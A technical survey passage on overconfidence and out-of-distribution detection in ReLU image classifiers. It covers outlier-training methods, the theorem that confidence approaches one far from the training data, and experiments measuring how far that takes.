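Vernekar and colleagues attribute this failure to the loss, which draws generated points towards places where the classifier is uncertain but doesn't make them surround the data. The KL term scores each point separately, so it can be just as low when all the points lie on one side of a cluster as when they surround it. They expected the problem to be worse in higher dimensions, where there is far more boundary to cover. Even if low confidence spreads outwards, the outliers must first cover the boundary it spreads from.

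### Searching for confident mistakes

The shared KL term has another weakness, visible in the last row of the table above. Outlier training should correct confident predictions far from the data, but the generator's loss is highest where the classifier makes them, so training steers the generator away from those places.

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* reverses the generator's objective. The generator maximises both the classifier's confidence and $\log(1 - D(x))$, so it is trained to produce inputs that the discriminator easily identifies as artificial but the classifier still labels confidently. The classifier is then trained to give every class equal probability on these inputs. The generator's objective measures confidence as $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel U)$, which is bounded, unlike $\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p)$, so the generator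 can't keep raising its score by pushing one class's probability towards zero.

With the invented values above, the location far from the data where the classifier is confident now scores 0.69, and the other three score zero or less. This objective doesn't keep the generated outliers near the data, so in principle the search could reach confident regions much further out. The tests used images, where the range of pixel values limits how far the search can go.

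In one test with a classifier trained on handwritten characters, Lee's generator produced what looked like complete characters, while the reversed generator produced well-defined fragments of them. The classifier detected clothing images almost as well as one trained on clothing images as outliers. For CIFAR-10, the reversed generator improved AUROC over Lee's by about 12% on average across three outlier datasets.

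Hein and colleagues search for confident mistakes without a generator, starting from noise so that they don't have to guess what the test outliers will look like. Half of their noise images are training images with the pixels shuffled, and half have random pixel values. They blur each image slightly to give it some of a photograph's smoothness, then stretch the contrast back to the full range. In the simpler of their two methods, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), each training batch is half labelled images and half noise, and the loss penalises confidence on the noise.

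Hein and colleagues worried that plain noise might take too many samples, and CEDA did leave confident predictions close to noise images. Their second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore alters each noise image before using it. If $z$ is the noise image, ACET looks for the nearby image $u$ with the highest confidence:

$$\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)$$

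The constraint lets each pixel change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. ACET can't find the allowed image with the highest confidence exactly, so it approximates it in 40 steps. In each step, it computes how the confidence depends on every pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the confidence, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. The step size is 0.0075, so 40 steps in the same direction cover 0.3. ACET then trains the network to be less confident on the altered image, which still looks like noise.

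Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training batch takes roughly 20 times as much computation as with CEDA. The search is also limited to images whose pixels each differ from a noise image by at most 0.3, so the noise still determines where it can find confident mistakes.

Training on noise helped with some real images but not others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, FPR95 fell from 78% with ordinary training to 15% with CEDA and 12% with ACET. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, it was between 71% and 72% with all three kinds of training. On classroom photographs, it was 67% with ordinary training and 68% with CEDA and ACET. Hein and colleagues noted that confidence is harder to reduce on outliers whose image structure resembles that of the labelled data.

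### Outliers synthesised from the labelled data

Recent methods have returned to using outliers very close to the data, which they compute from the labelled examples. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026), Tang, Du and colleagues look for places where a small change leads from one training image to a very different one. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (256 for small images) and reconstructs the image from that list.

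They then spread points evenly over the compressed space and assign each point to one of the training images. Every image receives an equal share of the points, and the assignment keeps the total squared distance between points and images as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution divides the space into cells, one per training image. At the border between two cells, the assignment jumps from one image to another. Tang and colleagues measure each jump by the angle between the two compressed images, $y_i$ and $y_j$, and keep the 10% of borders with the largest angles. From each of these they make outliers of the form

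$$\hat{y} = \lambda\, y_i + (1 - \lambda)\, y_j$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder turns $\hat{y}$ back into an image. The result, which they call an OTIS sample, typically mixes features of several classes. Half of each training batch consists of such samples, with equal probabilities as the target.

These outliers are close to the data because every $\hat{y}$ lies between two compressed training images. Tang and colleagues checked this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features computed by a standard network. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, including average confidence on three kinds of outlier. The lowest possible confidence is 10%.

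| Training outliers | FID to CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 86% | 77% | 5.8% |
| CEDA | 7.25 | 72% | 80% | 61% | 8.6% |
| ACET | 7.49 | 82% | 82% | 65% | 6.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 5.73 | 56% | 81% | 69% | 6.8% |
| OTIS | 2.45 | 13% | 65% | 30% | 7.5% |

OTIS samples gave the lowest confidence on all three, without any outside images. An ordinary classifier averaged 91% confidence on the OTIS samples, so training had plenty to correct. Samples from randomly chosen borders reduced confidence less, and samples made by simply mixing images or their compressed versions reduced it even less.

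Tang and colleagues' comparison with CEDA and ACET may understate how well the older methods work. They measured average confidence on house numbers of 72% for CEDA and 82% for ACET, whereas Hein and colleagues reported 33% and 26%, even though both teams' ordinary classifiers averaged 80% or slightly more. Test error with Tang and colleagues' own method rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, although they say it does not sacrifice accuracy.

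The gains were much smaller on ImageNet. FPR95 fell from 53% to 49% on photographs of plants and animals, and from 67% to 64% on a general collection. On textures, average confidence fell from 47% to 39%, but FPR95 stayed at about 66%.

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) make outliers from the features that feed the network's last layer, rather than from images. For each class, they compute the average feature vector and find the directions in which real examples vary least. Even a short step in one of these directions produces combinations of features that real examples don't have. To set the length of the step, they measure how unusual held-out examples of the class are, using a distance that accounts for the spread in each direction. They place the outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of that distance, so each one is about as unusual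 as the most unusual few per cent of real examples.

The loss here separates real features from synthetic ones by a score based on the energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, instead of using a uniform target. The energy depends on the overall size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. The network is therefore not a confident classifier in the strict sense, but the problem of where to put the outliers is the same.

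Karzanov and Detyniecki focused on outliers that resemble the labelled data. In one test, a classifier learned ten dog breeds, and the outliers were five other breeds, including Labradors. The other three tests used digits in unfamiliar colours, defective industrial parts and eye diseases. Training with their synthetic outliers gave an average AUROC of 93.5% over the four tests, compared with 84.6% without synthetic outliers. VOS, an earlier method that draws outliers from the tails of a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, reached 86.2%. NCIS, which generates outlier images with a diffusion model, reached 92.0%.

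The lead over NCIS may not be real. When Karzanov and Detyniecki repeated the training five times on each of the four datasets, AUROC averaged 91.4%. FPR95 on dog breeds averaged 24% in these runs, up from 0% in the main comparison.

The advantage over VOS also disappeared on the standard image tests, where most of the outliers were scenes and textures. Both methods averaged 90.8% AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers, and VOS was ahead for CIFAR-100, at 80.8% to 78.5%.

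## Why confidence approaches one far from the data

There are no training examples beyond the furthest outlier, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates. Far enough out in a fixed direction, each logit of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues proved that the gaps between logits therefore usually keep growing, which pushes the softmax confidence toward one.

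### Linear regions

A hidden unit in a ReLU network adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$ to the total $t$. The unit is on when $t$ is positive and outputs $t$ unchanged; when $t$ is negative, it is off and outputs zero. The network is nonlinear only because units switch between these two states.

Take a network with one hidden layer, and let $\Sigma$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at input $x$ and a 0 for every unit that is off. The logits are then

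$$f(x) = W_2\,\Sigma\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 \Sigma W_1}_{V}\,x + \underbrace{W_2 \Sigma b_1 + b_2}_{a}$$

As long as no unit switches, $V$ and $a$ stay the same, so every logit is an affine function of the input. Row $k$ of $V$ is the slope vector of class $k$, which gives the rate at which that class's logit changes with each input number. Extra layers add matrices to the product, but the result still has the form $Vx + a$.

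Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a linear region. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Each unit in the first layer switches at a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in higher ones). Once the first layer's states are fixed, the sums in the second layer are affine functions of the input, so those units also switch at flat boundaries, and the same holds for every later layer. So each region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit, and is therefore convex.

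Because the input space is unbounded, some of these regions must be unbounded too. The unbounded regions, which Vernekar and colleagues call "infinity polytopes", determine how the network behaves far from the training data.

### Every ray settles in one region

For any non-zero input $x$, the points $\alpha x$ move outward along a ray from the origin as the factor $\alpha$ grows. By Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues, this ray eventually enters one linear region and never leaves it.

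The ray eventually enters a region and stays there. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains everything between them. The ray therefore can't return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stop changing regions, and the last one it enters extends to infinity.

The argument works for any straight line, including one that starts at a training example. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) applies it to a single input number that grows while all the others stay fixed. This case is common in tables of measurements. For example, entering a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms makes that number 1,000 times too large, even though the rest of the record is ordinary.

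### The steepest logit wins

In the final region, the logit of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is

$$z_k = \alpha s_k + a_k, \qquad s_k = \langle v_k, x\rangle$$

where $v_k$ is the class's slope vector and $s_k$ is its slope along the ray. The offset $a_k$ doesn't change with $\alpha$, so at a large enough distance only the slopes matter. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{k^*}}$ gives

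$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha (s_{k^*} - s_l) + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

If no other class has the same slope as $k^*$, every difference $s_{k^*} - s_l$ is positive. Each exponent then falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, the sum shrinks to zero, and $p_{k^*}$ tends to 1. This is Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues.

Suppose the cat, chicken and dog classifier has logits of $0.2\alpha + 10$, $0.5\alpha$ and $0.4\alpha + 3$ along some ray (the numbers are invented).

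| $\alpha$ | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.99 (cat) |
| 35 | 17 | 17.5 | 17 | 0.45 (chicken) |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 23 | 0.88 (chicken) |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 43 | 0.999 (chicken) |

The cat logit is largest at first because of its offset, but the chicken logit eventually overtakes it because it has a larger slope. Confidence drops to near its minimum of one third where the three logits cross, then rises again. If we tested this network only up to $\alpha = 35$, we might conclude that it becomes less confident with distance.

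Hein and colleagues conclude that rescaling the softmax after training can't remove the problem. Dividing all the logits by a temperature $T$ lowers confidence, but it also divides every slope by $T$ and leaves their order unchanged, so confidence still approaches one as $\alpha$ grows. With $T = 10$, the confidence at $\alpha = 100$ falls from 0.999 to 0.61, but by $\alpha = 1{,}000$ it is above 0.9999.

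Vernekar and colleagues add the corollary that entropy tends to zero as confidence tends to one. With ten classes, for example, entropy can be as high as 2.30, but at a confidence of 0.99 it is at most 0.08. A detector that uses entropy instead of confidence therefore has the same problem far from the training data.

### Directions in which classes tie

The theorem assumes that no two classes share a slope vector in any region. Even then, it holds only for "almost any" direction, because two different slope vectors can still give the same slope along a particular ray. This happens when $x$ lies on the hyperplane $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$, which passes through the origin. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so the exceptional directions lie on finitely many hyperplanes. A direction chosen at random has zero probability of lying on one of them.

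Confidence can stay at 0.5 forever along a ray that runs exactly along the boundary between two classes, for instance. Along rays close to that direction, confidence does approach one, but slowly. Suppose the slope vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, and the ray starts where their logits are equal. Confidence reaches 0.99 after 4.6 units if the ray is at right angles to the boundary, but only after about 263 units if the angle is one degree.

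Shared slope vectors are a more serious exception because they can affect a whole region. If the two classes with the largest logits share a slope vector, the gap between their logits is constant throughout the region, and confidence approaches a value that depends on their offsets. Equal offsets give 0.5, but offsets that differ by 5 give 0.993. If the classes that share a slope vector don't have the largest logits, confidence still tends to one, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

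Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant. If the condition fails in one region, the theorem still holds for rays that eventually stay in other regions. They also left open how to train a network to have tied slopes in all its unbounded regions.

Ulmer and Cinà's proof assumes a related condition, that no class has a zero slope for any input number. They checked this in a small classifier trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. About 6.3% of the points they plotted broke the assumption, all in a single unbounded region. But a zero slope doesn't necessarily prevent certainty. If one class has a slope of 0 along a ray and the other a slope of 2, the gap between them still grows by 2 per unit of distance.

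### What outlier training leaves free

The theorem applies to any weights that meet its condition, whatever the training loss, so outlier training can prevent certainty far from the data only by producing ties between the leading slopes. Vernekar and colleagues argue that such ties are very unlikely to occur in every unbounded region, because nothing in the training enforces them. The KL term pushes the logits to be equal at the sampled outliers, which constrains their values there but not how fast they change further out.

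A network with one input and two classes, A and B, shows the difference. Let $g(x)$ be A's logit minus B's, so that A's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$, and suppose that

$$g(x) = 5x - 7.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 7.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$$

This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because $5x$ equals $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The training data are an example of A at $x = 1$, an example of B at $x = -1$, and outliers at 3 and $-3$. To the right of 1, the formula simplifies to $g(x) = 7.5 - 2.5x$, which gives these values:

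| $x$ | Role | $g(x)$ | Confidence | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labelled example of A | 5 | 0.993 | A |
| 2 | – | 2.5 | 0.924 | A |
| 3 | Training outlier | 0 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 4 | – | −2.5 | 0.924 | B |
| 5 | – | −5 | 0.993 | B |
| 7 | – | −10 | 0.99995 | B |

The left side mirrors the right, with the classes exchanged. The network fits the training data almost perfectly. It classifies both labelled examples correctly with a confidence of 0.993. On the outliers, the KL term and its gradient, $p_k - 1/K$, are exactly zero, so the outliers don't change any weight. Yet at $x = 5$, only two units past the outlier, the network is as confident as it is on the labelled examples. It also predicts B there, although the only example of B is on the other side of the origin.

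The line has to come down from 5 at the labelled example to 0 at the outlier, and then it simply carries on. To stop it at zero, we can add two more hidden units:

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3) - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 3)$$

This network outputs exactly 0.5 everywhere beyond the outliers, as Lee and colleagues hoped a confident classifier would. But it agrees with the first network at all four training points, so both have the same confidence loss. Their losses would differ if the training set included an outlier far enough out. An outlier at $x = 103$, for example, would give the first network a KL term of about 124 nats.

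The evidence suggests that training tends to find the solution without the extra bend. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) fitted small ReLU networks to points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the networks typically continued the trend they had at its edge. These were regression problems, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class, but a classifier's logits are also numbers that it has to extrapolate.

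### Flattening only delays the rise

More outliers can constrain the slopes. If we add an outlier at $x = 4$ to the example, the first network's KL term there is 0.64 nats, which adds to the loss that training minimizes. If both outliers lie in the same region and the logits are exactly equal at both, the difference between the logits must have zero slope in that region, because an affine function of one input that is zero at two different points is zero everywhere. With $d$ inputs, this takes $d + 1$ outliers that don't all lie on one hyperplane in every unbounded region, but a region that begins beyond the furthest outlier contains none.

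Training also brings the outputs only close to uniform, so some slope usually remains. Suppose outlier training in the two-class example has reduced the slope beyond $x = 3$ from 2.5 to 0.01 per unit. Confidence reaches 99% when the gap between the logits is $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, so the distance from the outlier is

$$\frac{4.6}{0.01} \approx 460 \text{ units}$$

At the original slope of 2.5, the distance was less than 2 units. Reducing the slope to 0.0001 would increase it to about 46,000 units, but confidence would still approach one.

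Ten units past the first outlier, a slope of 0.01 produces a logit gap of only 0.1, which gives a confidence of 0.525 and a KL term of 0.00125 nats. Removing the remaining slope would therefore barely improve the loss, even if there were outliers at that distance.

Whether 460 units is far depends on what the inputs measure. If the units are euros of income, many ordinary customers are further out than that. People often rescale inputs so that one unit is one standard deviation. A genuine measurement is then unlikely to be 460 units from the average, but a mistake can be. If body weight has a standard deviation of 15 kg, a weight of 70 kg entered in grams is over 4,600 standard deviations too high.

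### Which networks the proof covers

The proof requires a network whose logits are piecewise affine with finitely many regions. Hein and colleagues list the components that preserve this property: fully connected and convolutional layers, residual layers and other skip connections (which add a layer's input to the output of a later one), and average and max pooling. The activation can be ReLU or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The proof therefore applies to most of the image classifiers in the outlier experiments of 2017 to 2020.

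*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives a lemma that applies to other designs. Confidence can approach one only if the gap between the leading logit and every other logit grows without limit. A design that keeps these gaps bounded therefore cannot approach complete certainty, but it can still be very confident.

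**Networks that switch off.** If every unit in the last hidden layer is off, all the slopes are zero and the logits equal the output layer's constants. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) found this in a trained network called GOOD, which comes from earlier work on keeping confidence provably low in a small neighbourhood around each training outlier. When they moved away from 100 photographs in random directions, GOOD's confidence stayed low, while that of the ordinary classifiers approached one. All the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off everywhere they checked far from the data.

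Training on outliers can produce the ties that the theorem excludes, at least when the loss covers whole neighbourhoods instead of single points. This lowered GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 87%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. Meinke and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the same behaviour in directions they didn't try. Leaky ReLU units never switch off completely, so a network that uses them can't produce zero slopes in this way.

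**Sigmoid activations.** A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. Along a ray, most first-layer units approach one of these two limits, so confidence eventually settles at a fixed level. The gap between two logits can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between their last-layer weights, plus the difference between their constants, but this limit is often too high to prevent near-certain predictions. With 500 hidden units and weights that differ by 0.1, the gap can reach 50, which corresponds to a confidence of 1 minus about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. When Vernekar and colleagues replaced ReLU with sigmoid units in their experiment, the network still made confident predictions far from the data, though on fewer of the test outliers.

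**Smooth relatives of ReLU.** Many recent networks use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. Ziomek and colleagues point out that GELU and a similar function called Swish behave like ReLU for large inputs. At 5, for example, ReLU outputs 5 and GELU outputs 4.999999. Such a small difference probably doesn't prevent the logits from growing, but the proof relies on linear regions, which GELU networks don't have. Ulmer and Cinà left the extension to GELU as an open question.

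One way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks and average their probabilities. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under similar conditions on the slopes, the confidence and entropy of the average approach fixed values as one input number grows. If each network becomes certain, the average depends on how many of them agree. If three out of five predict cat and two predict dog, the average probability of cat approaches 0.6, and if all five predict cat, it approaches 1. The average can therefore be less confident than the individual networks, but only if they extrapolate differently.

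Batch normalisation, a common layer, rescales each unit using the average and spread of its values over a batch of training examples. After training, the network uses fixed estimates of both, so the layer subtracts one constant and divides by another. This is an affine function, so the theorem applies unchanged. Rashid and colleagues note that batch normalisation bounds the logits on the training set but not on test inputs, which can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

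Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation, computing both separately for each input, so it cancels changes of scale. If two units have values of 3 and 1, their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the layer outputs 1 and $-1$. Values of 300 and 100 give the same outputs. Everything computed from these outputs stays bounded, including the logits, and Rashid and colleagues conclude that such networks don't approach complete certainty.

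Networks with layer normalisation can still be confident everywhere along a ray, because normalisation stops confidence from rising further but doesn't lower it. Suppose the next layer computes the gap between two logits as 2.5 times the difference between the two normalised outputs above. The gap is then 5 and the confidence 0.993, whether the original values were 3 and 1 or 3 million and 1 million.

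Ziomek and colleagues studied how training affects such networks, using a theory that treats layers as infinitely wide. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output over random starting weights grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps that average bounded for every finite training set. In their curve-fitting experiments, the outputs of networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off outside the training range. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, since they also show that other weights can fit the training data equally well and give arbitrarily large outputs. Their results are about the size of a predicted number, so they don't show at what confidence a classifier would level off.

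### Transformers

Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image classifiers. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and they apply a softmax inside the network, so the logits aren't piecewise affine. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which bounds the logits if the last such layer comes after the final skip connection. If a skip connection bypasses that layer, the input's scale can still reach the output. The question of infinite distance doesn't arise in the same form for text, because a text input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be multiplied by a number.

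There is little direct evidence about transformers, and it concerns unfamiliar inputs rather than extremely distant ones. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on increasingly unusual inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards the average of the training labels, which is close to the opposite of what the theorem describes. If all classes are equally common, this average is the uniform distribution that outlier training aims for, and these networks approached it without being trained on outliers.

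One of the networks was DistilBERT, a small language transformer, trained on Amazon reviews and tested on reviews by other customers. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident on their mistakes, so some of the movement towards the average probably comes from this selection rather than from the shift.

The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features in the later layers because they match the trained weights less well. The network's constants then dominate the output, and these tend to encode the average label. The same pattern appeared in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither. An exception was digits altered to fool the classifier, which produced larger features than normal digits and predictions that moved away from the average.

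These findings are compatible with the theorem because none of the test inputs was geometrically far from the training data. In their mathematical analysis, Kang and colleagues assume that every input has a length of at most 1. Most of the analysis also uses ReLU networks without bias terms, where multiplying an input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. If inputs in an unfamiliar direction produce logits at 1% of their usual size, inputs 100 times as far in that direction produce logits of the usual size, and inputs farther still produce larger ones.

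*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) attributes overconfidence in transformers to training that keeps increasing the size of the outputs, since larger outputs give higher confidence and a lower loss. It proposes limiting how fast the output can change as the input moves, but this limit doesn't force the slopes to zero. For example, if the gap between two logits can grow by at most 0.01 per unit of distance in the input, a classifier that starts from equal logits can still reach 99% confidence after 460 units.

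## Confidence measured far from the data after outlier training

Theorem 3.1 shows that confidence approaches one along almost every ray, but it doesn't give the distance at which a network becomes nearly certain. That could be just past the training outliers or a million units away. The distance depends on the slopes the network learns in training, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Boundary outliers in the plane

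Vernekar and colleagues used two classes of points in a plane, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One class was centred at (−10, 0) and the other at (10, 0). The network had two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units, like the one in Lee and colleagues' demonstration. Vernekar and colleagues counted any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier. For the test, they scattered outliers evenly over the square $[-50, 50]^2$, whose corners are 64 standard deviations from the nearest centre.

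After training with the confidence loss on outliers close to the clusters, the network made highly confident predictions for many of the test points farther from the clusters, so neither confidence nor entropy could separate those points from the labelled data. When trained with the same loss on outliers from the whole square, the network distinguished the clusters well from the rest of the square. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or inputs. Sigmoid networks also failed, but less severely.

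The evidence for these results is a handful of plots. Vernekar and colleagues don't report what share of the test points received a confident prediction, how many outliers they trained on, or how much the results varied between training runs. Training on outliers from the whole square worked, but the test outliers came from the same distribution. None lay outside the square, so the test doesn't show how the network extrapolates. By Theorem 3.1, its confidence should rise again somewhere beyond the edge.

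*Exactness at Inference* (2026) offers an explanation for the failure with boundary outliers. A ReLU network can change slope only where one linear region meets another, and training places these bends where there is data. When networks of a fixed size learned the curve $y = x^2$ between −3 and 3, giving them more points cut the error by almost a factor of ten but hardly changed the number of bends, which moved to better places. Training has no data to position bends beyond the outermost points, so the last slope continues indefinitely. Sigmoid networks extend a constant output instead, which is consistent with their milder failures.

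### Why Lee and colleagues saw low confidence

Lee and colleagues trained a network on outliers from $[-20, 20]^2$, and it stayed uncertain throughout $[-50, 50]^2$. This seems to contradict the result with boundary outliers, but the results probably differ because Lee and colleagues used outliers that filled the smaller square instead of following the edges of the clusters.

A filled square contains outliers at several distances in the same direction. Suppose the gap between the two logits is zero at an outlier near a cluster and then grows by 2.5 per unit, as in the earlier example with one input. An outlier 8 units further out would have a gap of 20 and a KL term of 9.3 nats, so training would push hard to flatten the slope. If every outlier is close to a cluster, none lies that far out, and the steep slope adds nothing to the loss.

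Lee and colleagues' network was therefore probably almost flat at the edge of the smaller square, and their plot extended only 30 units further along each axis. Over that distance, a slope of 0.01 per unit would raise confidence from 0.50 to 0.57, which is hard to see on a plot. Confidence would reach 0.99 before the edge of the plot only if the slope were at least 0.15 per unit.

This is an inference, since neither team measured the slopes, but it would make the two results compatible. It would also mean that Lee and colleagues' experiment supports placing outliers throughout the area around the data, not just along its boundary.

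### A sphere around the images

Later the same year, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers in a similar way in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*. The labelled data were handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Both datasets contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is a point in 784-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues' GAN generated the boundary samples used to train the confident classifier.

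The test outliers came from the surface of a sphere centred on the origin, which is an all-black image. The sphere's radius was the distance from the origin to the farthest image in the labelled data. The table shows each classifier's FPR95 on these outliers.

| Labelled data | Ordinary training | Confident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
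| Ten kinds of clothing | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Five kinds of clothing | 86.5% | 89.6% |

The confident classifier did worse than an ordinarily trained one in all four cases. AUROC also fell each time, most sharply with ten kinds of clothing, from 48% to 30%. Outlier training therefore made random points on the sphere look more like clothing to the classifier.

The sphere isn't very far from the data, however. Its radius can't exceed 28, the length of an all-white image, and some of the labelled data may lie on it or just inside it. A random direction in 784 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given image, so a typical point on the sphere is at most about 40 units from an image, while two valid images can be up to 28 units apart. Points on the sphere differ from images mainly in that about half their pixel values are negative.

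So this test provides little evidence about the limit that Theorem 3.1 describes. It does show that low confidence on the generated outliers didn't extend even to nearby regions that contain no possible images. This may be partly because the GAN's samples cover only part of the boundary, as Vernekar and colleagues had already found.

### How far noise must be scaled

To measure the distance at which a network becomes certain, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and multiplied all the pixel values in each image by the same factor $\alpha$. For each of 10,000 images, they searched for the smallest $\alpha \ge 1$ at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%, and they reported the median factor.

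The table compares ordinary training with ACET, the paper's method of training on noise images altered to raise confidence. It also gives average confidence on the kind of noise ACET uses in training, before any scaling. The lowest possible confidence is 1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the other datasets.

| Labelled data | Confidence on unscaled noise, ordinary | Confidence on unscaled noise, ACET | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET |
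|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 46% | 10% | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72% | 10% | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 10% | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

ACET reduced confidence on unscaled noise to the minimum for all four datasets, but its effect further from the data varied widely. For digits, it raised the scaling factor needed to reach near-certainty so much that no real input would reach it. It multiplied the median factor by about 5.6 for CIFAR-10 and by less than 2 for house numbers, and left the median unchanged for CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues' conclusion that ACET needs significantly larger factors than ordinary training therefore holds for only three of the four datasets.

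A noise image with 3,072 numbers has a length of about $\sqrt{3072/3} = 32$, so these factors mean that the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training typically reached 99.9% confidence about 260 units from the origin, and the ACET network about 1,450 units from it. Valid images of this size are at most about 55 units apart.

With ten classes, and the other nine tied, 99.9% confidence requires the leading logit to exceed the others by about 9.1. If the logits start out equal, the factor of $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ for digits means that this gap grows by only about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ each time $\alpha$ rises by 1. Most of the network's units may switch off along these rays, as they did in the GOOD network, but Hein and colleagues didn't check this.

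A detector can fail well before confidence reaches 99.9%, because it accepts scaled noise as soon as the confidence on that noise passes its threshold, which has to be low enough to accept most real images. On CIFAR-10, ACET's average confidence on real test images was 94.8%. The factors in the table therefore probably overstate how far an outlier has to go before a detector accepts it.

The test also covers only a narrow range of directions. All the pixels in a noise image are positive, so every noise image lies roughly 30 degrees from a plain grey one, and any two are roughly 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles. ACET's training noise points in similar directions to the test noise, which should make the test easier for ACET.

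### Noise multiplied by 10,000

Rashid and colleagues also tried other directions and tested Outlier Exposure. In a plot of a synthetic two-class problem, the confidence of a network trained with Outlier Exposure drops just outside the labelled data but rises again farther away.

For their main experiments, they trained classifiers on five image datasets. The 300,000 training outliers came from the cleaned collection in the Outlier Exposure repository, and all results are averages over five training runs. They made two kinds of distant input:

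- **Scaled noise:** a uniform noise image with every pixel multiplied by 10,000.
- **Random direction:** a uniform noise image moved 10,000 units in a direction chosen at random.

The table gives FPR95 for four kinds of training, with scaled noise before the slash and random directions after it. The "worst-case variant" perturbs the network to create harder outliers and then applies Outlier Exposure to them. Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give labelled data low energy and outliers high energy. Both methods start from a network that has finished ordinary training.

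| Labelled data | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Worst-case variant | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% / 99.9% | 56.6% / 99.8% | 56.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Clothing | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% | 38.4% / 81.6% |
| House numbers | 99.4% / 99.8% | 99.4% / 85.4% | 99.9% / 99.3% | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 99.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% | 100% / 100% |
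| CIFAR-100 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

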